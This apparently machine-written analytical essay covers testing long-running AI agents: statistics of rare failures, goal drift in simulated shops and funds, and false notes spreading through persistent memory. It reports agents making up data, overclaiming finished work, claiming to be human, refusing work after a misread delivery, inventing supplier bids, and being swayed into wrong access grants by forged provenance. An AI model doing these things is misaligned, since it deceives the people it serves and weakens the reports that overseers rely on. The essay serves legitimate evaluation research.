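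Editing a feature out of an agent's history can create a situation that never existed. If a tester deletes a pushy customer's messages, the money refunded to that customer is still missing from the bank account. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) took agents that had entered a wrong value in a task and corrected them in two ways. Agents got 66% of the remaining items right after a truthful note, compared with 51% after a note of equal length with no useful content. Rewriting the history so that the agent seemed to have entered the right value, while the wrong one stayed in place, lowered the share from 50% to 44%. It is safer to go back to a point before the feature appeared, or to undo its effects in the world as well.

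### How many runs

Project Vend's shopkeeper claimed to be human in one episode over 35 days, so the best estimate of the rate is one per 35 days. If such episodes occur independently and at a constant rate, the 95% interval for a single event is 0.025 to 5.6 expected events, or about one episode every 1,400 days to one every 6 days. The best estimate is probably too high, because nobody would be calculating this rate if the episode had not happened.

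A tester trying to reproduce the failure needs enough agent-days (the number of agents times the days each one runs). If the failure occurs once per 35 agent-days on average, the chance of not seeing it in *t* agent-days is e^(−t/35), which falls to 5% when *t* is 35 × ln 20, or about 105. Seven agents would take 15 days to reach that total. But if the true rate is once per 1,400 agent-days, the chance of seeing the failure in 105 agent-days is only about 7%, and a 95% chance takes about 4,200 agent-days.

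Agent-days are interchangeable only if the risk of failure stays constant throughout a run. If the failure needs a month of accumulated notes, 105 fresh agents running for one day each may never produce it.

A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If an agent fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* of roughly 3/*n*, so 30 clean runs still allow a failure rate of 10%. Pakhomov and colleagues report this kind of limit for their own method of restoring saved states. In one environment, all 20 of the states they checked restored correctly, which still allows a fault rate of about 17%, and 200 out of 200 in another allow about 2%. (They used a two-sided interval, which is slightly more cautious than 3/*n*.)

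Comparing two arms, one with the feature and one without, takes more runs. Suppose the agent fails 5% of the time without the false notes and 20% with them. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning that a real difference of this size would reach statistical significance in four experiments out of five. The approximate number of runs per arm is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.80] / (0.20 − 0.05)² ≈ 72,

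and a slightly more careful formula gives 75. With ten runs per arm, the arm with the false notes would show no more failures than the other about a quarter of the time. Telling 5% from 10% takes about 435 runs per arm.

Even these figures assume independent runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp planned, but have not run, an experiment that continues each of 288 saved states three times per arm. They expected the 864 runs per arm to be worth only 400 to 550 independent ones, because runs of the same task resemble each other. They calculate that this design could detect differences of 8 to 10 points when the agent succeeds about half the time. An earlier draft gave 4 to 5 points, which they now say did not follow from their formula. In ReLiveGym, repeated runs of one set-up varied a great deal. Jin and colleagues made three to six runs per set-up and chose not to rank individual combinations.

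Few field tests could include this many runs. Two arms of 75 runs each would cost $150,000 if each run cost $1,000, as Kapoor and colleagues' iPhone app did. Runs from saved copies cost less because each starts shortly before the failure. A tester can also count a more common failure of the same kind, such as any invented fact about an order, if it has the same cause as the rare one.

### A failure that needs two features

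These calculations test one feature at a time, and some failures don't appear that way. Suppose the shop agent makes false promises only when its notes are wrong and a customer insists on a date. The invented failure rates might look like this:

| | Customer accepts "soon" | Customer insists on a date |
|---|---|---|
| Notes are correct | 2% | 2% |
| Notes list the order as placed | 2% | 40% |

If a tester starts from a clean sandbox and adds either false notes or an insistent customer, but not both, the failure rate stays at 2%. No number of runs will help, because neither feature has any effect alone, and the tester may conclude that the field failure was a fluke.

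Starting from the field run gives the opposite impression, that each feature explains the whole 38-point difference. Correcting the notes lowers the failure rate from 40% to 2%, and so does calming the customer. Adding the two effects gives 76 points, which counts the difference twice. Shah describes the same double counting for pairs of steps and divides the blame with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Here it would assign 19 points to each feature. In an artificial case where two steps shared the blame equally, Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45.

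The remedy is to fill in all four cells. About 20 runs per cell would usually show a gap this wide. But six features have 64 combinations, or 1,280 runs at that rate, so testers will probably have to choose the pairs that look plausible from the log.

Pakhomov and colleagues stopped agents just after a database write, then independently varied whether the record reported success or failure and whether the change was actually in the database. Two models continued from 65 such points, for 1,040 runs in all. When the change was missing, agents completed 28% of tasks after a success message and 45% after a failure message. When the change was present, they completed 49% after a success message and 38% after a failure message. Averaging the two cases would hide these opposite effects and show the success message lowering completion by only about three points. Only the failure message stated that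 no data had changed, and Pakhomov and colleagues concede that this difference may explain part of the result.

### Sufficient causes and actual causes

Failing to reproduce a failure in the sandbox is weak evidence that the feature didn't cause it. If the failure occurs on average once every 35 agent-days, a test of 20 agent-days with the true cause present still has a 56% chance of producing no episode. The sandbox may also lack a second feature that the failure needs, the provider may have changed the model since, or the agent may have recognised the test. A clean result is stronger evidence when the tester has made enough runs to rule out the field rate and has closely copied the other field conditions.

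Reproducing a failure shows that a feature can cause it, but doesn't establish that the feature caused the original failure. Suppose adding false notes produces false promises in 40% of saved copies. The notes are then enough to cause the failure at that rate under those conditions, but something else could have caused the original promise. For example, the supplier's website might have shown "delivery tomorrow" beside an item that the agent had only looked at.

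The log can sometimes show whether the notes or the web page caused the promise. If the agent had not opened its notes before it wrote the promise, the notes did not cause it, however reliably they cause such promises in the lab. If both the notes and the web page were in the context window, the investigator can continue copies of that run with one of them removed. This can mislead if either was enough alone, because removing only one then changes little and neither looks like a cause. Removing both and then restoring each one alone would show that each was sufficient. The investigator may still be unable to tell which one caused the original promise, but someone repairing the shop would want to fix both.

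## Whether weeks of runtime make agents abandon their goals

When an agent stops doing its job in the fifth week, the long runtime is an obvious possible cause. The main field example is o3 and GPT-5, which left their AI Village goals for spreadsheets. This is goal abandonment, in which an agent drops its goal altogether, while goal drift is a gradual departure from the goal. A sandboxed test that resets after an hour is unlikely to show either.

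The later GPT-5.2 has not behaved this way, which suggests that the problem lay in the older models. But OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and Tekofsky's account ends that month, so the model had a few weeks at most to drift from its goals. It also presumably started with an empty memory, while o3 had accumulated months of notes.

The Village's agents may not have needed weeks to abandon their goals either. Tekofsky writes that the models of early 2025 often got stuck or distracted within minutes to hours, and the agents worked for only a few hours each weekday.

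### Two weeks on one row

AI Digest's *Design the AI Village benchmark for open-ended goal pursuit* describes one spreadsheet episode. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the account, which carries a warning about inaccuracies. In the summer of 2025, the organisers asked the agents to design a benchmark for open-ended work and test themselves on it. For the first ten days the agents wrote documents, including scoring rubrics and classification schemes. Then an organiser pointed out that they had done almost nothing else and asked them to start doing things. Claude Opus 4 immediately switched to building small web prototypes. AI Digest credits it with completing 50 benchmarks, though Tekofsky says it completed only a fraction of the 50 or more it claimed.

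Two days after the organiser's message, o3 set out to restore one missing row in the shared score sheet. It searched the sheet's version history with a scrollbar that kept jumping back, and was still scrolling when the goal ended on the 26th day. AI Digest counts 79 agent hours for the whole goal, so o3 spent much less time than that on the row over its two weeks.

Repairing the score sheet was arguably part of the assignment, and o3 treated this small means to the goal as the goal itself, which isn't quite abandonment. The behavior also didn't take weeks to develop. The agents preferred documents from the first day, and o3 went back to one almost as soon as somebody asked for something else. The long runtime let the detour last two weeks, but it does little to explain why o3 took it.

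### What grows as a run gets longer

Runtime combines at least three quantities, and a tester can vary each of them separately.

The first factor, elapsed time, reaches the model only as a date stamp or as a change in the world. To vary it alone, a tester can continue copies of a saved agent with identical histories, telling half of them that it is the next morning and the other half that it is three weeks later. A simulated clock makes this easy, but it leaves out some of the changes that happen over real weeks, such as a provider updating the model or a website changing its layout.

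The second factor is accumulated text. To test its effect, the tester keeps the date fixed and gives copies of the agent different amounts of history, with harmless filler as a control.

The third is the number of wake-ups, when the scaffold restarts the agent after a pause. Each time, the agent has to use the text in front of it to work out what it was doing, and it can get this wrong. A tester can vary the number of wake-ups by splitting the same work into five sessions or fifty.

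Runtime could matter even if none of these changed the agent, because a longer run has more chances to go wrong. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dropping its goal in any cycle and never returns to it. A scaffold that wakes it every half hour produces 1,680 cycles in five weeks, so the chance that it drops the goal in that time is 1 − 0.999^1,680, or 81%. In a two-hour test the chance is 0.4%. The agent could therefore pass its test and fail weeks later without becoming any less reliable. A tester can check whether reliability changed by comparing the failure rate per cycle in early and late cycles, among agents that are still on task. If the rate stays flat, runtime only gives the failure time to happen, but if it climbs, something that accumulates is making the agent worse.

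### Vending-Bench: breakdowns in a simulated shop

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests long runs by having models operate a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, finds wholesalers by web search, orders by email and tells a second agent to stock the machine. Another language model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculates daily sales from the price, the season and the weather. Each action moves the clock forward by five minutes to five hours, and the agent can skip to the next morning. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. A run covers up to several simulated months and takes five to ten real hours. The agent sees the last 30,000 tokens of its history and can keep notes outside that window.

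Each model attempted the task five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. Sonnet's worst run ended at $476, and every model had runs that broke down.

The breakdowns usually began when the agent assumed that goods had arrived by the morning of the delivery date in a supplier's email. It told the second agent to stock them and got an error, because deliveries could arrive later in the day. A person would have waited or checked again. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent declared the business closed, reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime, and refused to work despite hundreds of automatic reminders to continue. An o3-mini agent started writing its tool requests as ordinary sentences, which did nothing, and continued for about 1,300 messages.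 A Gemini 2.0 Flash agent gave up, then recovered more than 800 messages later when it noticed the date on an old email.

These agents abandoned their goal. To find out whether the length of the run was responsible, Backlund and Petersson compared the day sales stopped with the day the context window filled. Across nine models the correlation was only 0.167, and they conclude that the breakdowns do not seem to come from memory limits.

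That correlation only weakly supports the conclusion. It rests on nine averages, one of them for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 although its window took 111 days to fill. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81, so the result depends on whether that one model is included. The 0.81 figure doesn't establish the opposite conclusion, since a model whose runs collapse early probably gets low numbers on both measures.

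Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context window filled, and o3-mini for 34. The input had stopped growing by then, so its growth cannot have caused the breakdowns. But a full window also starts to drop old messages, such as the record of last week's order. For seven of the nine models, the average date when sales stopped came after this began, so forgetting may still have caused the breakdowns.

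An experiment on window size is also evidence that forgetting isn't the main problem. Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the agents with larger windows did worse. Sales also declined over time with the smallest window. If losing old messages were the main problem, a larger window should have helped. The experiment used only one weak model, though, with five runs per setting, and the results varied widely.

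The most plausible explanation is that a long run contains many deliveries, and an agent that misreads one may not recover. Once an agent refuses to work, its history also fills with its own refusals. Testers could check whether this matters by deleting the refusals from a saved copy of the agent that reported its fee to the FBI and seeing whether it goes back to work.

Later versions of the test don't settle the effect of length because they changed several things at once. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the second version runs for a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000. In a variant where agents run competing machines, Claude Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows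 Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It held on to its goal too tightly, inventing supplier bids and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds.

The final balance is therefore a poor measure of whether an agent stays on task. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 earned much less than earlier Opus and Sonnet models and showed none of the deceptive behaviour seen in other recent Claude models. Its honesty may explain some of the difference in earnings. *AutoVend* (2026), a later benchmark of the same kind, argues more generally that final outcomes give little information about why an agent succeeded or failed.

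### Goal drift in a simulated fund

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, came closer to isolating the effect of accumulated text. Their agent manages a fictional investment firm's stocks, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. Each step is one trading quarter. The available stocks fall into two groups, so buying for one goal works against the other. The drift score is the proportion of money the agent put towards its goal in an undisturbed baseline run, minus the proportion in the test run. An agent whose proportion drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.2. They tested four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini), with 20 random seeds per set-up.

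For 30 quarters in the first experiment, the agents received news and emails that favoured the other goal but never ordered them to adopt it. Agents with a plainly stated profit goal ended with drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93. Drift fell significantly in every model when the instructions added that profit was their "one and only goal" and told them to ignore emissions. The runs were equally long, so the change in wording caused the drop.

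In the second experiment, the agent first had to pursue a temporary goal, such as building up the fund through profits, and then return to cutting emissions. The longer the temporary phase, the more the agents drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, but in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell old ones.

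Arike and colleagues then tested why a long first phase caused drift. When they replaced the whole phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token, drift mostly fell far below its earlier level, so the amount of text explained little. When they instead kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies and tool calls with random strings, drift rose with the number of strings. They infer that agents copy the patterns of behaviour in their own history. Most of the correlations behind this second result were not statistically significant, and they call it only suggestive.

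I would add two reservations to theirs, both about the design. First, a single repeated token is much easier to ignore than five weeks of customer email. Second, an agent that copies random strings makes no trades, and the score counts this as the greatest possible drift even though the agent has not turned to the other goal. The o3-mini agent that stopped making tool calls in Vending-Bench may be an unplanned example of the same thing.

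Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the first experiment with newer models. Every model except GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, stayed at or near zero drift for all 30 quarters. They then took one run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had each newer model continue it for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal on their own, mostly continued the drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched on usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably kept to the goal.

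The histories in the two conditions covered the same number of quarters under the same pressure, so their content mattered more than their length. However, all the takeovers began from a single transcript, and each model had ten runs. In a second simulation, where agents ranked emergency-room patients, the effect of an inherited history depended heavily on the environment.

Swapping the model to find the cause of a failure can mislead if the new model receives the old one's history. The new model may pick up the old one's habits from that history, and the investigator may then wrongly blame the setting for a failure that began with the old model. A second arm in which the new model starts without that history makes this mistake less likely.

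Menon and colleagues also changed an agent's written goal after 15 quarters and left the earlier history in place. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal at once, while Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently carried on with the old one. The AI Village's organisers create a similar situation whenever they assign a new goal to an agent with months of memory, so some apparent goal abandonment there may be an agent still pursuing its previous goal.

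### Longer tasks without the weeks

Two other studies give agents longer tasks but don't run them for weeks. Wang and colleagues collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models on web, operating-system, database and robot tasks, and lengthened the tasks in controlled increments. Success fell as the tasks got longer, but the length at which it collapsed depended on the domain. A simulated robot that reliably moved one block could fail completely at a three-step task, while web agents coped with similar numbers of steps. Planning errors and forgotten constraints also made up a larger share of the failures on longer tasks.

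This shift is some evidence that longer tasks do more than give agents extra chances to make the same mistakes. But a long task has more constraints to forget and a longer plan to get wrong, so the mix of failures could change even if the agent handled each part equally well.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and collaborators, contains 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of them and earned 54.8% of the possible partial credit. On the longest tasks, completion fell towards zero while partial credit stayed high. A constant error rate would produce much the same pattern. An agent that passes each checkpoint 95% of the time would complete 25% of tasks with 27 checkpoints, which is about the average number, and 6% of tasks with 54.

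The logs do contain something closer to goal drift. Agents dropped constraints stated in their instructions and missed messages that arrived partway through. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own errors. All of this happened within 500 steps, so agents can lose track of their instructions without running for weeks.

### A week of work and three weeks asleep

ReLiveGym, the replay environment of Jin and colleagues, has eight tasks that span two weeks to two months of simulated time. Some are routine, such as compiling a daily digest of Reddit posts, reporting prices every hour, or keeping a fund's records up to date. Others require judgement, such as forecasting events or spotting news before a market reacts. Jin and colleagues ran eight models, mostly cheaper ones, because a stronger model could use up the budget.

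They also varied how the agent wakes up. With a sleep tool, the agent chooses how long to pause. With a watcher, it writes a small program that wakes it when something happens. With a fixed schedule, the scaffold wakes it at set times, and the agent can add wake-ups but can't remove the scheduled ones.

One agent, running Claude Haiku 4.5 with the sleep tool, produced its daily digest for a week, then slept for three weeks and tried to deliver all the remaining digests on the last day. ReLiveGym's scaffold drops the oldest history once the history exceeds 60,000 tokens but always keeps the instruction. The agent therefore still had the daily requirement in its context window when it went to sleep, so losing the text of the goal can't explain the failure.

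The wake-up method explains more. The table gives average scores, with the standard deviation across repeated runs. The first two rows give the percentage of work done correctly and on time. In the third row, 100 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than always predicting the average rate.

| Model and task | Sleep tool | Watcher program | Fixed schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, daily digest | 42 ± 24 | 82 ± 29 | 96 ± 4 |
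| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, hourly prices | 57 ± 34 | 99.8 ± 0.1 | 37 ± 28 |
| GPT-5.6 terra, forecasts | 17 ± 8 | 34 ± 10 | −5 ± 10 |

Within each row, the model, the task and the simulated weeks are the same. Haiku's digests were nearly perfect when the scaffold woke it every day, so a month of simulated time was not enough to make it neglect them. More wake-ups are not always better, though. In the forecasting task, agents on the fixed schedule woke most often and kept pushing their predictions towards certainty, which made the predictions worse.

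Some agents failed because they never changed at all. In a task that asked agents to pick out Reddit posts that would become popular, agents with the sleep tool usually chose an interval at the start and kept it, and the weekly median moved by less than an hour. One agent on Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus woke every 12 hours and scored 5.5, while another run that woke every six hours scored 38. Another Qwen agent did nothing at every wake-up for the whole run. Someone who saw only the results after a month might call this goal abandonment, although the cause lay in the first few hours. (Jin and colleagues also tried giving agents feedback on their past choices, which helped with some of these early mistakes.)

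In every task, the largest source of variation was between repeated runs of the same model with the same wake-up method, even among the five strongest models. Jin and colleagues attribute some of this variation to habits that persist for a whole run, such as sleeping too long, so they don't treat it all as noise. For the hourly price reports, the typical spread between runs was 27.5 points with the sleep tool and 4.7 with the fixed schedule. The AI Village had only one instance of each model, so the difference there between o3 and GPT-5.2 could just be variation between runs.

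### Vague goals, awkward interfaces and missing feedback

Vague goals are the best-supported rival explanation for the Village's spreadsheets. "Design a benchmark" leaves an agent free to decide that one more document is progress, and three agents independently drafted nearly the same framework, which suggests that the assignment led them to it. Tekofsky also notes that even the late-2025 agents often became less effective once they had done the most obvious tasks. Wording also mattered in the experiments. Explicit goals reduced drift in all four models that Arike and colleagues tested, and GPT-5 mini kept perfectly to its goal in the takeover experiment only when the prompt included an explicit requirement to use the whole budget, including money already invested.

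The awkward interface probably accounts for much of o3's two weeks. A person can restore a row in seconds, and a scaffold with a function for reading old versions of a sheet would have made it a single tool call. The Village's agents work by looking at a screen and clicking, which early-2025 models were weak at, and the "trapped" Gemini agent also lost most of two weeks to misclicks. An agent stuck on a subtask because of its interface can look like one that has abandoned its goal.

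The effect of missing feedback is harder to judge. For ten days nobody told the agents that documents were not enough, and Claude Opus 4 changed its approach as soon as somebody did. But o3 received the same message and returned to working in a spreadsheet two days later, so feedback was not sufficient for every model.

Nobody seems to have reproduced the spreadsheet episodes. Researchers have reproduced the broader pattern of an agent working normally and then stopping, in Vending-Bench with models from 2024 and early 2025 and in ReLiveGym with Claude Haiku 4.5. In both, the simulated weeks passed in much less real time, and the most likely causes were a misread delivery date and a tool that let the agent sleep. The evidence that runtime itself makes an agent less committed to its goal is therefore weak. What an agent's history contains, how the scaffold wakes it and how clearly the goal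 was stated have all had larger measured effects than the length of the run.

No study described here has varied elapsed time while keeping the text and the wake-ups fixed. Testers could start cheaply with the daily digest, because Haiku's lapses with the sleep tool appear to be common and each run costs about $6. They could save agents after a good first week, then continue half of them with that week's conversation and half with only the instruction and the date. If both halves went to sleep for three weeks, accumulated text would not be the cause. Another two groups could keep the conversation and differ only in the date. Each group of 75 runs would cost at most about $480.

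## How persistent memory carries errors from one session to the next

The text that builds up over a long run can also be wrong. A sandboxed test erases a false statement at the next reset, but an agent in an open setting may copy it into its notes, which the scaffold then shows to the model in later sessions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of persistent memory, calls an agent "always-on" if its behaviour depends on what earlier sessions stored, whether or not it runs all the time. Of the six properties the survey uses to describe each stored item, two matter most for tracing a failure. Provenance is the record of where an item came from and how it has changed since. Recoverability is whether anyone can undo the item and the decisions based on it. In the 435 works coded for the survey, researchers paid more attention to storing and retrieving items than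 to correcting or removing them, and rollback was the rarest capability. Many scaffolds therefore probably keep notes without any record of their origin.

### How a guess becomes a fact

In a hypothetical case, an agent has to report how many people visited a charity's website last week, but the statistics page won't load. It puts 1,200 in its draft as a placeholder. At the end of the session it writes the note "Website: 1,200 visitors last week", and the scaffold drops the conversation that contained the failed page load. The next day the model receives this note in a list with others copied from real pages, and it can't tell which one came from a placeholder. It emails the figure to a donor. A day later the figure is in the agent's notes, its sent mail and perhaps the donor's reply, so an agent that checks may find three sources that agree.

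The agent does not intend to deceive anyone on the second day, because nothing in its context window marks the figure as a guess. A better model might have refused to guess, and a better scaffold might have stored the failed page load with the note or made the agent look up a figure again before sending it to anyone.

*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) compares these mistakes with source-monitoring failure, in which people confuse what they were told with what they saw, and with the sleeper effect, in which a claim from an unreliable source keeps influencing people after they have forgotten the source. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts a psychological test of source monitoring. The user supplies the second word of some word pairs and the model makes up the others, then the model has to identify which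 words were its own. A tester could similarly ask an agent a month into a run which figures in its notes it looked up, and check its answers against the log.

### o3's placeholder data

Tekofsky reports that o3, an agent in the AI Village, habitually made up plausible placeholder data when it couldn't find the real data, then forgot that the data was fake. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* calls these inventions "placeholder expansions" and offers them, along with o3's habit of assuming that it owned every task, as a guess at why the model seemed deceitful, although the organisers had not caught it expressing an intention to lie. Some of the inventions spread. For example, the other agents accepted o3's 93-person contact list.

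Neither account establishes at what point o3 lost track of what it had made up. It may have written the figure in its notes without a label, or it may have labeled it "placeholder" and later ignored the label. It may also have forgotten within a single session, in which case persistent memory prolonged the mistake but did not cause it. The Village publishes its agents' memories and reasoning, so an investigator could look for the session in which a figure first appears and the note that carried it forward. If that note included the word "placeholder", teaching the agent to label its guesses would not have been enough to prevent the mistake.

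### Gemini's log of bugs

During the Village's merchandise contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro saved notes on repeated interface errors to its memory. According to Tekofsky, these notes led it to expect the next misclick to be a system bug too. An editor's note in AI Digest's *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* attributes most of these "bugs" to Gemini's own mistakes, though its terminal did have a real fault at one point. Gemini also wrote to the organisers' help desk and ignored the reply.

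The stored error here is an interpretation, which may make it harder to correct than a factual error. Anyone can disprove a wrong visitor count by opening the statistics page. But an agent that already believes the interface is broken will record its next misclick as further evidence, so the log of supposed evidence grows whether or not the belief is true.

The Village's report leaves open whether a fresh Gemini instance would "develop the same pattern" or whether the pattern was "path-dependent", because the organisers had only one instance and one memory per model. Later events offer some evidence for each explanation. According to AI Digest's *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, the Village's director told Gemini that its problems were mainly user error. Gemini accepted the correction and stored it as "The Day 252 Operational Reset", but then asked the help desk about "game-breaking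 bugs" again during a chess tournament. The habit persisted despite a correct note, which is some evidence that it belongs to the model. But the correction probably shared the memory with months of older entries, and it seems to have been a dramatic story about Gemini's framework, when a rule such as "try the click twice before reporting a bug" might have been more useful. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that by 2026, after more than 1,427 hours of running, Gemini was blaming a "hostile, intelligent adversary".

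However, Gemini's claims about broken interfaces led other agents to doubt their own computers, so text alone can produce some of the effect in a different model.

A tester could answer the Village's question by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a working web page and a product to list. Half the runs would include its old log, and the other half would include harmless notes of the same length. Since the page works, any bug Gemini reported would be false. If the runs with the log contained many more false reports, the memory would be part of the cause. Repeating both halves with another model would show how much of the remaining difference comes from Gemini itself.

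### Counting the false notes

Some simple arithmetic shows how much difference memory can make. Suppose that in each session an agent has a 5% chance of adding a false note, and that the agent or its owner has a 2% chance of catching and deleting each false note already there. Starting from empty notes, the expected number of live false notes after session *n* is

E(n) = 0.98 × E(n − 1) + 0.05 = 2.5 × (1 − 0.98^n),

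which is about 2.2 after 100 sessions. For an agent that starts afresh every time the figure is 0.05, since only the current session can contribute. The chance of at least one live false note is about 89% with memory and 5% without. Both agents invent things equally often, so a test that resets after one session would find no difference between them.

The table shows the expected number of live false notes under a few other assumptions.

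| Assumption | After 20 sessions | After 100 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.83 | 2.2 |
| Agent writes false notes half as often | 0.42 | 1.1 |
| Checks catch false notes twice as often | 0.70 | 1.2 |
| Each false note also has a 3% chance per session of producing another | 1.1 | 8.5 |
| Agent starts each session with empty notes | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Copying matters most because one false note can produce others, as when the invented visitor count goes into a monthly summary and the summary goes into a plan. If copying adds false notes faster than anyone deletes them, the expected number grows without limit.

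Copying also makes the average a poor predictor of any one agent's errors. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models answer questions from a store of records and write their answers back into it, with no deletions. Runs that started with 90% of the records false mostly ended either nearly clean or nearly all false. Only 3.6% of 220 runs ended in between, compared with the 20.6% expected if results had been spread evenly, and only 8.2% ended close to the average. An average of 2.2 false notes per agent could similarly come from many agents with none and a few with dozens. The first few steps largely decided which way a run went, so an hour spent checking an agent's notes in the first week probably does more good than an hour in the fifth.

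### What memory systems write down

The 5% in the example is hypothetical, but *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) measured how often agents write unsupported notes by auditing memory entries against the conversations that produced them. About a fifth had no support even after a search of the wider history. An unsupported entry can still be true, so a fifth is an upper limit on the share of entries that were invented.

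*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tests for a failure closer to o3's mistake. It evaluates six systems that extract facts from conversations and store them, using long simulated conversations between an assistant and 20 invented users. In some conversations, the assistant makes a false remark about the user, who neither confirms nor denies it. On the shorter of two datasets, the five systems with inspectable stores saved between 19% and 55% of these remarks as facts. The system that saved the fewest false remarks captured only 15% of the true facts it should have stored, while the one that saved the most captured 74%. Some systems may therefore avoid false memories mainly by storing little.

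In *HaluMem*'s tests of six memory systems, fewer than 62% of the entries each system stored were accurate. Five of the six also missed more than half of the updates, such as a change of job, and so kept the old fact. The tests used chat histories, not agents that send emails or place orders, so they don't measure the harm these errors would cause. The results do suggest that investigators should look for missing notes as well as false ones. Luna, the shop manager that forgot its own attendance policy, may have had a true note that never reached its context window.

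### How a hedge disappears

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, isolated the step in which a note loses its uncertainty. Kwon gave two commercial memory products, mem0 and LangMem, tentative remarks, such as that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion. Both always turned this remark into a flat statement that she was an administrator, while a control that stored the original words never did.

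Kwon then gave different versions of the false claim directly to five models that had to decide on access requests. Alice actually had the lowest clearance. When the note flatly described her as an administrator, every model granted 81% of the requests. When it described her as "probably" an administrator, the two Claude models granted none and the other three granted 24% to 40%. Attributing the claim to a source, either with "A user states" or with a forged reference to a "system of record", had almost the same effect as the flat statement in four of the five models.

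Kwon's results also suggest that labeling doubtful notes may not reliably prevent these errors. With an "unverified" label, wrongly granted requests fell from 77% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but stayed at 77% for GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5. Telling the models directly not to trust the note stopped the wrong decisions, but only because they passed every request to a human, including those where the note was correct. Chen, Chen and colleagues similarly found that marking the origin of records in their store changed the outcome only when the marked records were more likely to be true.

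Checking a second source worked better. When Kwon let three of the models look Alice up in a reliable directory, all three made the right decision every time. For a shop agent, the supplier's order confirmations could serve as the directory. Vendo, whose notes listed items it had not bought, would have found no confirmations to match them. Kwon's experiments are small, and the directory was always right, so they don't show what happens when the second source is stale too. That can easily happen in an open setting, where the sent mail an agent checks may contain its own earlier mistake.

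A note that was true when it was written can also become false. When a conversation mentioned that Alice had lost her administrator rights, both products updated their stores and the agent (on Claude Sonnet 4.6) granted nothing improper. When she lost them in a session that the agent never saw, it granted 69% of requests with one product and 75% with the other. Suppliers change their prices and staff change jobs while an agent is running a shop, but a sandboxed test with a fixed set of facts has no such changes.

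### Damage from rewriting notes

Many scaffolds periodically have the model condense its experience into lessons, which can introduce new errors. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles that it had solved without any memory. The model updated a file of lessons after each puzzle, with access to the correct solution. After ten rounds, it solved about 53% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved all of them. The experience was identical and correct in both cases, so the repeated rewriting caused the decline. Zhang and colleagues found that the model grouped unrelated puzzles and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. Ten repeats on a larger set gave a smaller drop, from 58.5% to 38.5%.

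Newer models that were free to manage their own memory still declined after improving at first. Over 400 steps, Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, while GPT-5.5 rose from 78% to 80% and then fell to 68%. An agent with memory that passes a two-day trial may have been near its peak performance during the trial.

Raw records of past runs avoid this rewriting, but they can also pass on mistakes. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) studied a driving agent that imitates its stored runs. The agent almost immediately performed worse than a version with error-free records. Adding noise to the initial records made its performance drop rapidly within 500 runs, even though it stored nothing new.

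Deleting a false lesson doesn't remove its effects either. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a wrong rule shapes what the agent does, the scaffold stores those runs, and the agent later derives the same wrong rule from them. They call this error reproduction. Their data on it are associations consistent with the mechanism, but don't establish it. They did directly compare storing advice with discarding it. In both arms the agent could write itself advice for the current task, but in only one did it keep the advice for later tasks. Discarding the advice gave better results in all four settings, by between 3 and 28 percentage points. In the charity example, removing the note about 1,200 visitors is only part of the repair, since the agent can pick up the figure again from its email to the donor.

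### Wiping the notes removes the learning too

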